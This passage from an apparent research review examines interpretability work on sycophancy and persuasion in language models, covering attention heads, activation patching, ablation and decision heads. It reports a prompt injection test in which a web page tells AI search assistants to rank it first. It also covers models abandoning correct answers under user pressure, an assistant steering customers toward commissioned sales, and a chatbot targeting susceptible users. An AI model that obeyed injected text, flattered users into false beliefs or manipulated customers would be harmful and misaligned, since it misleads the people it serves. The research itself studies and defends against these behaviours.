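*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had earlier selected heads by their causal effect rather than by probe accuracy. It used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows particular routes through the network, to find heads in Llama-2-13B that changed the model's preference for the sycophantic answer. These heads also attended more strongly to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", but they still had an average attention score of 0.54 on the remaining tokens. The intervention showed that the heads affect the model's preference, but not that their attention to the doubt does. A large shift in a head's attention doesn't always mean that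 the head has a large effect. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the head whose attention shifted most barely changed the model's output.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, suggest that attention to the doubt may be only part of the mechanism. They studied science questions that a model answers correctly until the user objects. When the user named a wrong answer, a small set of fairly early heads in Llama-3.1-8B carried the user's opinion to the position where the model answers. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave in, so the share of sycophantic answers started at 100%. It fell to 13.5% when they replaced the outputs of four of these heads with their outputs from a prompt without the opinion.

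When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the heads that mattered only under this vaguer challenge strongly encoded the model's correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, allowing a different one. If they are right, a researcher who looked only for attention to the user's doubt could miss heads that act on the model's first answer.

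This explanation is partly an inference. The patching showed that the heads help produce the change of answer, and the probes showed what information the heads carry, but neither directly showed suppression. Chen and colleagues also patched whole head outputs, so they did not test the attention weights separately. Their result for "Are you sure?" covers only Llama and Mistral models, because Gemma-2-9B backed down on too few questions to analyse.

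### Identifying a sycophantic model from its attention

Attention patterns might also help an auditor tell which of two models is sycophantic. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. The experiment repeated one by Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Kundu trained three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a very small chat model. In every training question, the user hesitantly suggested an answer. Kundu taught one model in each pair to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion. On test questions, the sycophantic models agreed with the user every time, while the honest models accepted a wrong suggestion 16–23% of the time.

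Claude received the weights of both models, labelled X and Y at random, and had to say which was sycophantic and where in the network they differed. In one condition it could analyse the weights but not run the models. In the other it could also write up to 15 texts to submit and see the resulting attention patterns, but not the models' answers. Kundu ran two attempts per pair in each condition.

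| Result | Weights only | Weights and attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, correct identifications | 0 of 4 attempts | 3 of 3 pairs |
| Claude Opus 5.5, correct identifications | 6 of 6 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Claude's average confidence | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Heads named by Claude that passed the attention check | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

GPT-6 Astra seems to have succeeded only because it had access to attention patterns. Claude succeeded without them, so they could only have made it more confident and its location more precise. Claude noticed that late heads in one model copied answer labels such as "B" much more strongly. It could do this analysis because Kundu had supplied the table that links the model's vectors to words, and it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra had the same help.

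The last row of the table favours the condition with attention patterns. A head passed if, on 200 new prompts, its attention to the user's suggestion was at least 0.10 higher in the sycophantic model and at least twice as large. With weights alone, Claude made claims about what heads copy, which this check cannot confirm, and Kundu did not ablate any of the heads. The check does confirm a clear difference in attention. Head 1 of layer 12, which attended mainly to the question in the honest models, attended to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic ones.

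This behaviour is well suited to attention analysis because repeating a suggestion is a copying task, like those of induction heads and name-moving heads. The honest models did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, so Claude was only distinguishing models that copy the user from models that don't. There were only three pairs, and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the six successes are not independent. An auditor of a commercial chatbot would rarely have a matching honest model for comparison. An auditor who could see the chatbot's answers would not need the attention patterns, since a few questions with wrong suggestions would expose a model that always agrees.

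### Sycophancy as a stand-in for steering

In all of these experiments, the user's pressure influences the model, which is the reverse of steering. The result can be the same, though, because a user who sincerely asks "are you sure?" and gets a false answer may come away believing it. Chen and colleagues list reinforced false beliefs among the harms of sycophancy, and few users would endorse being misinformed. But the model need not be pursuing a goal. It may have learned only to respond to an objection with an apology and a different answer, without representing what the user will believe afterwards.

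Sycophancy and steering can require opposite replies. Suppose the customer tells the shopping assistant, "I don't think I need a coat this warm, are you sure?" A sycophantic assistant agrees and loses the sale. An assistant steering the customer toward a sale that earns a commission treats the same remark as an objection to overcome. Heads that attend to the doubt could be active in both cases, so their attention would not distinguish sycophancy from steering.

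Sycophancy tests can also miss steering altogether, as they did in the 2024 feedback experiment, where a therapy chatbot learned to target susceptible users.

Even as a measure of sycophancy, "are you sure?" is narrow. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven commercial models judge short moral stories, then put them under several kinds of pressure. Compared with a control without the user's remark, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5-mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge that named no alternative added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13.1 points and the challenge 21.7. Across ten of the models, the rankings under stated opinions and under bare challenges had an average correlation of −0.01.

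Their control, which repeats the request without expressing doubt, also matters for the results on Gemma and Llama. Models sometimes change an answer simply because someone asks again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems. Genadi and colleagues did not include this control, so some of the answers they counted as dropped under pressure may have changed because the request was repeated.

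## A sycophancy study in which the largest attention shift had no effect

Genadi and colleagues found heads that attend to the user's doubt, but they didn't test whether that attention matters. *Gotta Catch them all*, by Shreyans Jain, Alexandra Yost and Amirali Abdullah (2026), comes closer to such a test. It measured the attention of 96 heads in one model, then removed heads and recorded how the output changed.

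### Three kinds of sycophancy

The study used Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google. Jain, Yost and Abdullah used GPT-4o-mini to write 948 short situations that put someone under social pressure to agree. They varied in setting (such as work, family or healthcare) and type of pressure (such as flattery, an appeal to authority or the risk of a quarrel). In one, a respected doctor praises a patient, Sarah, who has unspoken concerns about her treatment.

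The system prompt assigned Gemma several roles, and Gemma replied to each situation in every role. One role seeks harmony and softens its views to keep people happy. Another seeks approval and uses charm to gain social standing. A third avoids conflict and gives way because disagreement feels risky. A neutral role, honest and respectful, served as the baseline. In Sarah's case, all three sycophantic roles thanked the doctor without mentioning her concerns, while the neutral role thanked the doctor and then raised questions about the treatment plan.

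The roles are based on traits from personality psychology, but the researchers don't claim that the model feels warmth or fear.

### Text and activations

The three kinds of sycophancy were hard to distinguish by reading the replies. GPT-4o-mini read each reply and chose among five roles: the four above and a blunt one that always corrects mistakes. It was right 57.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. GPT-4o-mini recognised the blunt role in 92.2% of cases and approval-seeking in 72.0%, but harmony-seeking in only 48.6% and conflict avoidance in 18.7%.

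Linear probes on the model's activations separated the four main roles perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer in the study. This doesn't show that activations reveal a motive that the text hides, because the probes had information that the judge lacked. The judge saw only the reply, while the probes had labelled training data and used activations from the end of the prompt, after the model had processed its role description and before it began its reply. Each role had one fixed description, so a probe only had to detect which of four texts was in the prompt.

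Jain, Yost and Abdullah therefore wrote 80 more scenarios without any role description. New probes at layer 18 distinguished the three kinds of sycophancy with 96.7% accuracy (58 of 60 scenarios). However, each kind had a different trigger: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or recognition, or a hostile person who might retaliate. A probe could therefore do well by detecting an angry person in the scenario. The labels also came from the design of the scenarios, not from the model's responses. The researchers accept that patterns in the text might explain why the probes could tell the three kinds apart.

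In a harder test, the researchers applied probes trained on the role descriptions to the new scenarios. At layer 18, the probes' accuracy was 35%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 58.3% after the researchers corrected for the constant shift that a role description causes in the activations. With the same correction, accuracy at layer 22 was 81.7%. The two sets of activations therefore seem to share something, though it could be just the presence of anger or praise.

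The model's output also depended very little on the directions that distinguished the roles. Removing 32 of them from a layer had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions.

### Six measurements for each head

The study covered six layers with 16 heads each. For every head, it compared six measurements between the sycophantic roles and the neutral one.

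| Measurement | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly the head spreads its attention |
| Span | How far back in the text the head attends |
| Persona fraction | The share of attention on the role description |
| Situation fraction | The share of attention on the situation |
| KL-bucket | How attention moves between stretches of the prompt |
| Output norm | The length of the vector that the head writes |

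The first five depend only on attention weights. The output norm also depends on the value vectors, so it captures some information that a heat map leaves out.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah used these measurements to identify heads that might matter, then tested them by ablation. They set a head's output to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. KL divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same.

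### Head 12 of layer 26

This head had the largest shift in attention under all three sycophantic roles, but removing it barely changed the output (the paper gives no separate number for this effect). Jain, Yost and Abdullah conclude that the shift results from information about the role already in the residual stream and does not cause the sycophantic reply.

This is plausible, because once earlier layers have written information about the role into the residual stream, the queries and keys of many later heads will change, whether or not those heads do anything important. But the ablation shows only that the shift has little effect, not where it comes from. One could test that by adding the directions for a role to the activations of a neutral run and checking whether the head's attention shifts. The researchers added such directions in another experiment but report only the effect on behaviour.

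Two heads in layer 30 also turned out to have little effect. The researchers had proposed that head 13 was specific to conflict avoidance and head 15 to approval-seeking, but removing either one produced a KL divergence below 0.00025 under every role.

The shift in head 12 might still help detect sycophancy, since it appeared in all three sycophantic roles, but it would mislead anyone trying to explain or prevent the behaviour.

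### Head 7 of layer 30

This head poses the opposite problem, because a detector that used only the six measurements would miss it. None of them flagged it, even though Jain, Yost and Abdullah describe it as the most specific to sycophancy of all 96 heads, with a score of 13 to 23 times baseline.

The specificity score is questionable, however. The paper defines it as the effect of setting a head's output to zero divided by the effect of replacing that output with an average. A high score therefore implies that the average is a good substitute for the head's output, but the paper interprets it as a sign that the average is a poor one. Under the harmony-seeking role, for example, zeroing head 10 of layer 22 gave a KL divergence of 0.005, and the head's score was 10.8, so replacing its output with the average must have given only about 0.0005. A high score may just identify heads whose output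 varies little between situations.

The study's comparison between sycophantic roles is easier to interpret. Zeroing head 7 disturbed the output 2.34 times as much under the harmony-seeking role as the average under the other two. Of the 96 heads, 26 had a ratio above 1.5 for harmony-seeking, and none did for the other two roles. So head 7 seems to have an effect that was not visible in its attention, but whether it is the most specific head is less certain.

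*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a transformer trained on a number theory problem. The positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention, but in activation patching the position for 31 had the largest effect. The position for 31 received almost no attention in the head examined, and 11 was not among the ten positions with the largest effects.

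### Head 10 of layer 22

Under every sycophantic role, the share of this head's attention on the role description rose by 0.22 to 0.23, and its output was weaker than under the neutral role. Jain, Yost and Abdullah interpret this as a general response to any sycophantic persona.

The length of the descriptions may explain much of the shift. The three sycophantic descriptions have 80 to 95 words each, and the neutral one has about 30. If the rest of the prompt had 140 words and a head spread its attention evenly, a 30-word description would get 30/170 of the attention, or 18%, and a 90-word description would get 90/230, or 39%. Length alone would then produce a rise of about 0.21. Real heads rarely spread their attention so evenly, so the close match may be a coincidence. But the study needed a neutral description of the same length to rule this explanation out, and the same problem affects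 the shift in head 12 of layer 26.

Even if head 10 does respond to personas, its attention can't distinguish the three kinds of sycophancy or show whether the model will act on the persona. One of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested hardly ever pushed its hidden sales goal, and a head that attends to the operator's instructions might look the same in that model as in one that exploits anxious customers. A model can also learn during training to steer users, as the therapy chatbot did in the 2024 feedback experiment, in which case there may be no instructions for the head to attend to.

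### Self-repair

The evidence that head 12 of layer 26 had no effect depends on ablation, which can mislead if later parts of the model compensate for the missing head. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. When the removed layers were in the middle of the model, later layers compensated, restoring about 70% of the score that the chosen word had lost. Some of this came from later attention layers that contributed more, and the rest from later MLPs that normally lower the leading word's score but now lowered it less.

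Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they removed single heads from models of several families. They compared the change in the correct token's score, or logit, with the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is the part of the score that the head contributes without going through later components:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

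If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied a lot from one token to the next and was incomplete on average. Rushing and Nanda argue that important heads therefore usually still stand out, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. They also advise against setting heads' outputs to zero, which is how the sycophancy study removed its heads. This can shrink the residual stream, and the model's final normalisation step then scales up everything that remains.

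*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different account of self-repair. The researchers had four models, including Gemma-2-9B-it, judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Most of the later components they tested opposed this signal in the unmodified model, and the opposition faded as the researchers weakened the signal. On this account, self-repair happens because existing opposition fades, not because other components take over after an ablation. They tested only true-or-false judgements, so the account may not apply to whole replies.

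Even if head 12 of layer 26 had a counterweight, the attention shift would be no more important to the user. If the head adds 1.0 to the score of a flattering word and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. That understates what the head writes, but it correctly measures how much the reply depends on the head.

A backup head would matter more, because if either of two heads is enough to produce an output, removing one has no effect, even if that head was producing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching in the opposite direction in such cases. Here, that would mean copying head 12's output from a sycophantic run into a neutral run and checking whether the reply becomes more sycophantic. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that interventions that only disrupt a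 working run cannot find every part of such an either-or arrangement.

### Removing several heads together

Jain, Yost and Abdullah looked for compensation by removing groups of heads and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

| Heads removed | Role | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Harmony | 0.0057 | 0.0322 | 0.18 |
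| Six | Approval | 0.0023 | 0.0138 | 0.17 |
| Six | Conflict avoidance | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.24 |
| Ten | Harmony | 0.0696 | 0.0723 | 0.96 |
| Ten | Approval | 0.0519 | 0.0350 | 1.48 |
| Ten | Conflict avoidance | 0.0606 | 0.0479 | 1.27 |

Removing six heads together had about a fifth of the effect of removing each one alone, added up. The paper concludes that the six compensate for each other almost entirely, but compensation should make the joint effect larger than the sum. When only one head is removed, the others can cover for it, so the full effect should appear only when all six are gone.

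*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in GPT-2 small when it completes the sentence about Mary and John. Removing the three main name-moving heads reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

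A ratio below 1 is more likely to mean that the heads push the output in opposite directions. For small changes, the KL divergence from removing two heads that do not affect each other is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}_{12} \approx \mathrm{KL}_1 + \mathrm{KL}_2 + \langle \delta_1, \delta_2 \rangle$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in the model's output scores from removing each head. The last term is positive if the two changes point the same way and negative if they oppose each other. Two identical changes give a ratio of 2, unrelated changes give 1, and exactly opposite changes give 0. The ratio can take any of these values without one head compensating for another.

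Heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 fit this explanation. Under the harmony-seeking role, their single effects add up to 0.019, so at least one head has an effect of 0.0095 or more. Removing both had an effect of only 0.004, so removing the other head as well undid part of the damage. The paper calls them substitutes, but losing two substitutes should be worse than losing one. They also run in parallel in the same layer, so neither can respond to the removal of the other.

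These results don't show that head 12 of layer 26 has an effect. The paper doesn't name the six heads, so head 12 may not be one of them. If it is, removing it along with the other five still had very little effect. The ten-head results support the objection slightly more, because two of the ratios are above 1, as they would be with hidden backups. But heads that push in the same direction would also give such ratios, and removing all ten had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer.

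The objection is not refuted either. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant one when researchers remove one head at a time. Their method removes the main heads first, then measures how much each remaining head's effect grows. It identified the backups in GPT-2 small with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.603 for single ablations. Applied to Gemma, it could show whether head 12 becomes important once the other heads are gone. Even if it does, a dormant backup contributes nothing to an ordinary reply, so its attention shift would not explain the model's sycophancy. The shift would be a cause only if head 12 normally produces the sycophancy and another head takes over when it is removed. Measuring head 12's direct effect, as Rushing and Nanda did in their work, would help test that.

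### One model and one token

All of the head results concern the next token in a single model, and the first word of a reply may be a poor indicator of sycophancy. In Sarah's case, the conflict-avoiding reply began "That's so kind of you to say, Doctor" and the neutral one began "That's very kind of you to say, Doctor". The important difference is whether the reply goes on to mention her concerns, and a head could influence that while barely affecting the word "That's".

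Heads in Gemma-2-9B-it can have large effects when the next token is the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on this model, patching ten of its 672 heads lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 23.0%, and patching twenty lowered it to 13.1%. The patches changed whole head outputs, so these results do not show that attention shifts caused the answers. Sun and colleagues did find attention changes that cause a model to change its answer.

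The role descriptions also limit the study. They instruct the model to put social comfort ahead of careful checking, or social reward ahead of honesty, and the surrounding instructions tell it to stay in character. A model that attends to this text and defers to the user is following instructions, whereas users usually encounter sycophancy in models that nobody told to flatter them. The 80 scenarios without role descriptions avoid this problem, but the researchers used them only to test probes and did not repeat the head measurements or ablations. It is therefore unknown whether the three heads would behave the same way without a persona in the prompt.

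## How persuasive text redirects a model's attention

An attention shift can have almost no effect on the output, as with head 12 of layer 26 in Gemma-2, but some shifts change a model's answer. The best evidence for this comes from Sun and colleagues, who studied why chat models that can answer a factual question correctly get it wrong after reading a persuasive passage. They traced most of the change to one or two heads in each model, then altered only those heads' attention weights.

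### The persuasion test

Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-3 4B. Each of the 489 questions had four options and came with nine short appeals for the same wrong option, three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. In the persuasive prompt, the user made the appeal and then listed the options. In the clean prompt, the user said "I don't have a preferred answer here" and listed the same options in the same order. Both prompts included an instruction to put factual accuracy above agreeing with the user. The appeals still overturned between 34% (Gemma) and 63% (OLMo) of correct answers.

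To find the components responsible, Sun and colleagues ran each model on the persuasive prompt and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the clean prompt. In Llama, replacing head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47.28 percentage points, while the next most effective head raised it by 12. Gemma and OLMo also had one dominant head each, and Qwen had two. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads. The averages cover only cases in which the appeal clearly succeeded, which for Llama meant 277 question-appeal pairs.

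### From the appeal to the wrong option

The appeal comes before the options, so earlier heads can carry information from it to the option positions. To locate these heads, Sun and colleagues removed the wrong answer's name from the appeals. "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator", for example, became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept the edited appeals that no longer misled the model. They then copied the outputs of eight earlier heads at the option positions from the original prompt into the edited one. Llama's probability of answering correctly fell by 60 points, 72% of the difference between the two prompts. In Gemma, the same step accounted for only 12% of the difference, although copying in the opposite direction accounted for 63%.

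These heads attend heavily to the name. From the text of the wrong option, 28.6% of the attention they gave to the appeal went to the name, though the name made up only 5.5% of the appeal's tokens. This is the least certain step in the explanation, because the intervention replaced each head's whole output and did not isolate what came from the name.

The earlier heads change how strongly the decision head attends to each option. Its attention score for position *j* is approximately

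$$\text{score}_j \approx c\,(u_q \cdot r_T)(u_k \cdot r_j)$$

Here $r_T$ is the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and $r_j$ is the vector at position *j*. The directions $u_q$ and $u_k$ and the positive number $c$ are fixed for each head. The factor $u_q \cdot r_T$ is positive and the same for every option, so the option with the largest $u_k \cdot r_j$ gets the most attention. The appeal changes $u_k \cdot r_j$, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature.

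The decision head then copies the option it attends to. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, and a successful appeal moves the output from the correct option's cluster to the wrong option's cluster. In Llama, the head's value and output matrices map each option's vectors almost exactly onto the direction of that option's cluster (cosine similarity above 0.99). The head therefore does not seem to evaluate evidence itself.

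To test the feature directly, Sun and colleagues removed it from the decision heads' keys, then added eight standard deviations of it to one option. The models chose that option between 56% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the time, against 25% by chance. The rate stayed at about 25% when they added a random direction instead, or when they changed the values equally strongly while holding the attention weights fixed. Because the addition was so large, a model may never reach such a state by itself, which is a version of the problem that Wiegreffe and Pinter found in the 2019 experiments.

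In another test, closer to normal operation, Sun and colleagues changed the earlier layers but froze the decision heads' attention weights, and much of the effect on the answer disappeared. Copying only the attention weights produced by changing those layers into a fresh run restored much of the effect.

### Restoring only the attention weights

Replacing a head's whole output changes both its attention weights and its value vectors. To separate their effects, Sun and colleagues copied a decision head's attention weights on the list of options from the clean run into the persuasive run, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The table shows the average gain in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

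| Decision head | Attention weights only | Whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, layer 17, head 24 | 42.10 | 47.28 |
| Gemma-3, layer 29, head 11 | 56.87 | 65.72 |
| OLMo-2, layer 18, head 19 | 27.05 | 36.42 |
| Qwen-3, layer 24, head 31 | 28.16 | 36.10 |
| Qwen-3, layer 24, head 29 | 19.93 | 28.36 |

In Llama, changing only the attention weights gave 89% of the gain from changing the whole output. The lowest share was 70%, in one of the Qwen heads. Jain and Wallace rearranged attention weights in classifiers and often found the prediction hardly changed. Here, changing the weights of a single head among 1,024 was often enough to restore the right answer.

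To test whether the model was simply matching a name in the appeal with the same name in the options, Sun and colleagues replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The share of correct answers that the appeals overturned in OLMo fell from 63% to 39%, but the same decision heads still had the largest effects. This time the researchers redistributed attention only among the options, without taking any away from the appeal, and Llama's head still recovered 51 points, or 62% of the gap between the clean and persuasive runs.

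### Manipulated web sources

The second task was closer to a commercial setting. A model received a search query and four web documents and had to pick the best source. In the manipulated version, one document ended with a request that AI search assistants rank that page above all others. The system prompt included an instruction never to follow such requests, yet adding the request changed the choice in 31% (Gemma) to 59% (Llama) of cases.

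The heads from the first task mattered here too. Restoring the attention weights of Llama's decision head raised the probability of the original choice by 31.91 points, and restoring its whole output raised it by 32.19. In Gemma, however, a different head had the largest effect. The note is a command with no supporting argument, so the result shows that the mechanism applies to injected instructions as well as persuasion.

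### A small correction to the decision heads

Sun and colleagues then trained a correction for the keys of the decision heads and left the rest of each model unchanged. The correction adjusts the key at each position using two numbers computed from the vector there. Training rewarded attention to the correct option and penalised attention to the wrong one. The table gives accuracy under persuasion on questions held out from training.

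| Version of the model | Llama-3 | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.7% | 67.6% | 48.8% | 52.4% |
| Corrected decision heads | 75.1% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| Same training on random heads | 54.2% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 52.7% |
| Correction reversed | 22.2% | 36.6% | 7.1% | 14.8% |

The gains range from 12.30 to 41.27 points. The correction also helped against types of appeal missing from its training, and it left at least 95% of decisions on clean prompts unchanged. On the web task, the corrected models chose the manipulated page 29 to 47 points less often, but they also changed more of their choices when no manipulation was present, between 18% and 32%.

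Resisting persuasion is useful only if the model still responds to good evidence, and the decision heads are involved in responding to both. Sun and colleagues tested these heads on questions that are unanswerable until the prompt supplies a missing fact. Copying the decision head's output from the version with the fact into the version without it produced the right answer in 45% of cases in Llama and 47% in Gemma, but in at most 6% for either Qwen head. A correction that weakens the context's influence on these heads could therefore also prevent the model from changing its answer when the evidence warrants it. Preserving the model's answers on the clean prompts does not rule this out, because those prompts contained no new evidence.

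### Why attention was informative

The decision heads copy the option they attend to, so a head's attention nearly determines what it will write. With only four options, the alternatives are clear and a single probability can measure the result. Each persuasive prompt also has a matching version without the appeal, with the same options in the same order, so the researchers could swap attention weights between the two position by position and see what the appeal had changed.

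A heat map of the persuasive run alone would have been much less useful. The decision heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option, and punctuation like this often attracts attention for no interesting reason. Even a reader who knew what the line break stood for would learn only which answer the model was going to give, one token before it gave it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show that a more obvious pattern, attention to a suggested answer, can easily mislead. They studied cues that point to a wrong option without giving real evidence, such as "I think the answer is B", and looked for heads that attend to the suggested letter. In prompts with no cue, these heads attended most to a given wrong letter in 22% to 47% of cases where the model went on to choose it, compared with 4% of cases where it answered correctly. The attention therefore partly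 reflects an answer the model is already forming.

Most of the letter-attending heads they list for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B also had almost no effect when patched alone. The most important head in Llama-3.1 was head 24 of layer 17, the same position Sun and colleagues had found in Llama-3. That head usually attends most to something other than the letter, so a search for heads that attend to the suggested answer would have missed it.

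### A shared circuit for following cues

Gupta and colleagues compared four kinds of cue: a suggested answer, an invented earlier reply from the model, a piece of trivia about one of the wrong options, and a worked example of the same question with the wrong label. In the same three models, patching the eight most influential heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Only the suggested answer is an opinion from the user, so the circuit is not specific to pleasing people.

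The heads are also present before a language model is trained to be an assistant. Base models already follow such cues in plain text, and training one on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues made it follow cues in chat format too. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, usually strengthened the effect.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attention explains this last increase in two models. They ran the versions from before and after reinforcement learning on the same prompts and swapped their attention patterns in six middle layers. The swap moved each version's susceptibility to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In one model, some random sets of layers initially had an equally large effect, but those sets included the layer with the main decision head. The researchers then tried 20 new sets per model that avoided the circuit's layers, and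 none moved susceptibility by as much as 30%.

Chen and colleagues compared prompts containing a wrong opinion with prompts in which the correct answer had moved to another letter, which helps separate the effect of the user's opinion from that of the answer. In Llama-3.1, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both cases, so they seem to retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. The early heads that carry the user's opinion to the answer position mattered only when there was an opinion. These heads could still carry the opinion if it came after the options, even though it could then no longer change the options' vectors.

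### Turning attention down

If attention to a user's pressure changes the answer, reducing that attention should help. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, have the model first quote the parts of the prompt that contain pressure and the parts that contain evidence. When the model answers, they multiply its attention to the pressure by a factor $\lambda$ and rescale the rest. If the pressure originally had a share *s* of a head's attention, its new share is

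$$s' = \frac{\lambda s}{1 + (\lambda - 1)s}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, an attention share of 0.40 falls to about 0.17. The method also raises attention to the evidence and makes a similar adjustment in linear-attention layers.

When He and colleagues rescaled attention in Qwen3.5-9B, the share of answers that followed a user's wrong claim fell from 24.5% to 6.0%, while the share that followed a supplied passage rose from 50.5% to 60.2%. Applying the same rescaling to randomly chosen tokens gave 30.2% and 42.0%, so the gain depends on finding the right text. A system prompt explaining the difference between evidence and unsupported claims can achieve much of the same effect. When the claims and passages came in a second turn, the gap between following the passage and following the user on Qwen3.8-27B grew from 37 to 69 points with the prompt, and to 75 with rescaled attention.

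Ignoring users can reduce accuracy when they are right. After a correct suggestion, accuracy stayed at about 98% with $\lambda = 0.3$ but fell to 93% with complete suppression. However, He and colleagues kept only questions that the model already answered correctly, so the user's suggestion had no errors to correct.

Gupta and colleagues included questions that the model got wrong without help. In Gemma-2-2b, multiplying attention to the suggestion "I think the answer is X" by 0.1 removed 75% of the wrong answers added when the suggestion was wrong, but also 76% of the accuracy gained when it was correct. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1, the figures were 85% and 60%.

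Raising a model's attention to evidence so that it relies on the documents it is given would probably also make it easier to mislead with a manipulated web page. In He and colleagues' test, the passages that contradicted the model's answer were deliberately false, and the model scored a point for adopting their claims.

The trade-off may not be specific to attention. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two open models. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and reference works. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from users 21% of the time and from sources described as reliable 27% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%.

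Gupta and colleagues also blocked attention to a user's challenge, which Genadi and colleagues had not done in their study of sycophancy heads. With the challenge blocked in every layer, Llama-3.1 still withdrew 30% of its correct answers, down from 33%. Blocking attention to the scripted assistant reply that followed the challenge did not reduce withdrawals, but blocking both passages ended them. Either passage alone was apparently enough to make the model back down, so low attention to the challenge would not have shown that it had no influence. With both blocked, though, the model could see little besides the original question and its own correct answer.

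### A model as the persuader

In all of these experiments, the model is the one being influenced. A shopping assistant that steers a customer does the influencing, but it also has to pick from a short list when the customer asks which of two coats to buy. If its hidden instructions favour one coat, a decision head might copy that coat. Replacing the head's attention weights with those from a run without the instructions could show that the head's attention caused the recommendation.

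The sales pressure is a harder case because "Stock is nearly gone" need not appear in the prompt, so there may be nothing to copy. The sentence may depend more on the value vectors and the MLPs than on where any head attends. Sun and colleagues leave open whether their mechanism applies to free-form text, and the evidence is mixed. On open questions with short factual answers, patching the cue-following heads reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b but only 7.1% in Llama-3.1, where patching the best random set reversed 5.4%. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence for the heads that carry an opinion, since eight of the ten most influential were the same for open questions as for multiple choice.

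An equivalent experiment on steering would use pairs of conversations that are identical except that one system prompt mentions a commission and the other has neutral text of the same length in its place. Freely written replies would soon diverge, and their positions would stop matching. The researcher would therefore give both runs the same opening of the reply, then compare the probabilities of a pressuring and a neutral next sentence. Copying the heads' attention weights, value vectors and whole outputs from the neutral run into the commission run, one at a time, would show how much of the pressure depends on where the heads attend. The researcher would repeat the copying with random heads as a control.

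Even a clear result would show only how an instruction changes the model's words. To test for manipulative intent, the researcher would also have to vary the effect the words could have, for instance by telling the assistant that no customer will read the reply. An assistant that applies pressure because of its effect on the customer should then stop, while one that has only learned a sales script might continue. If the pressure returned when the researcher copied some heads' attention weights from the run with a customer into the run without one, attention would be part of how the expected effect shapes the reply.

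Shapira and colleagues ran a behavioural test of this kind for sycophancy. They told commercial models that either the user or only a private fact-checking grader would see the answer. A user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, even though separate checks showed that the models could identify the audience. Much of this sycophancy therefore does not seem to be aimed at winning the user's approval. If sales pressure also continued when no customer could read it, a learned habit would be the more likely explanation.

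## Predicting deception in sales and advice from attention

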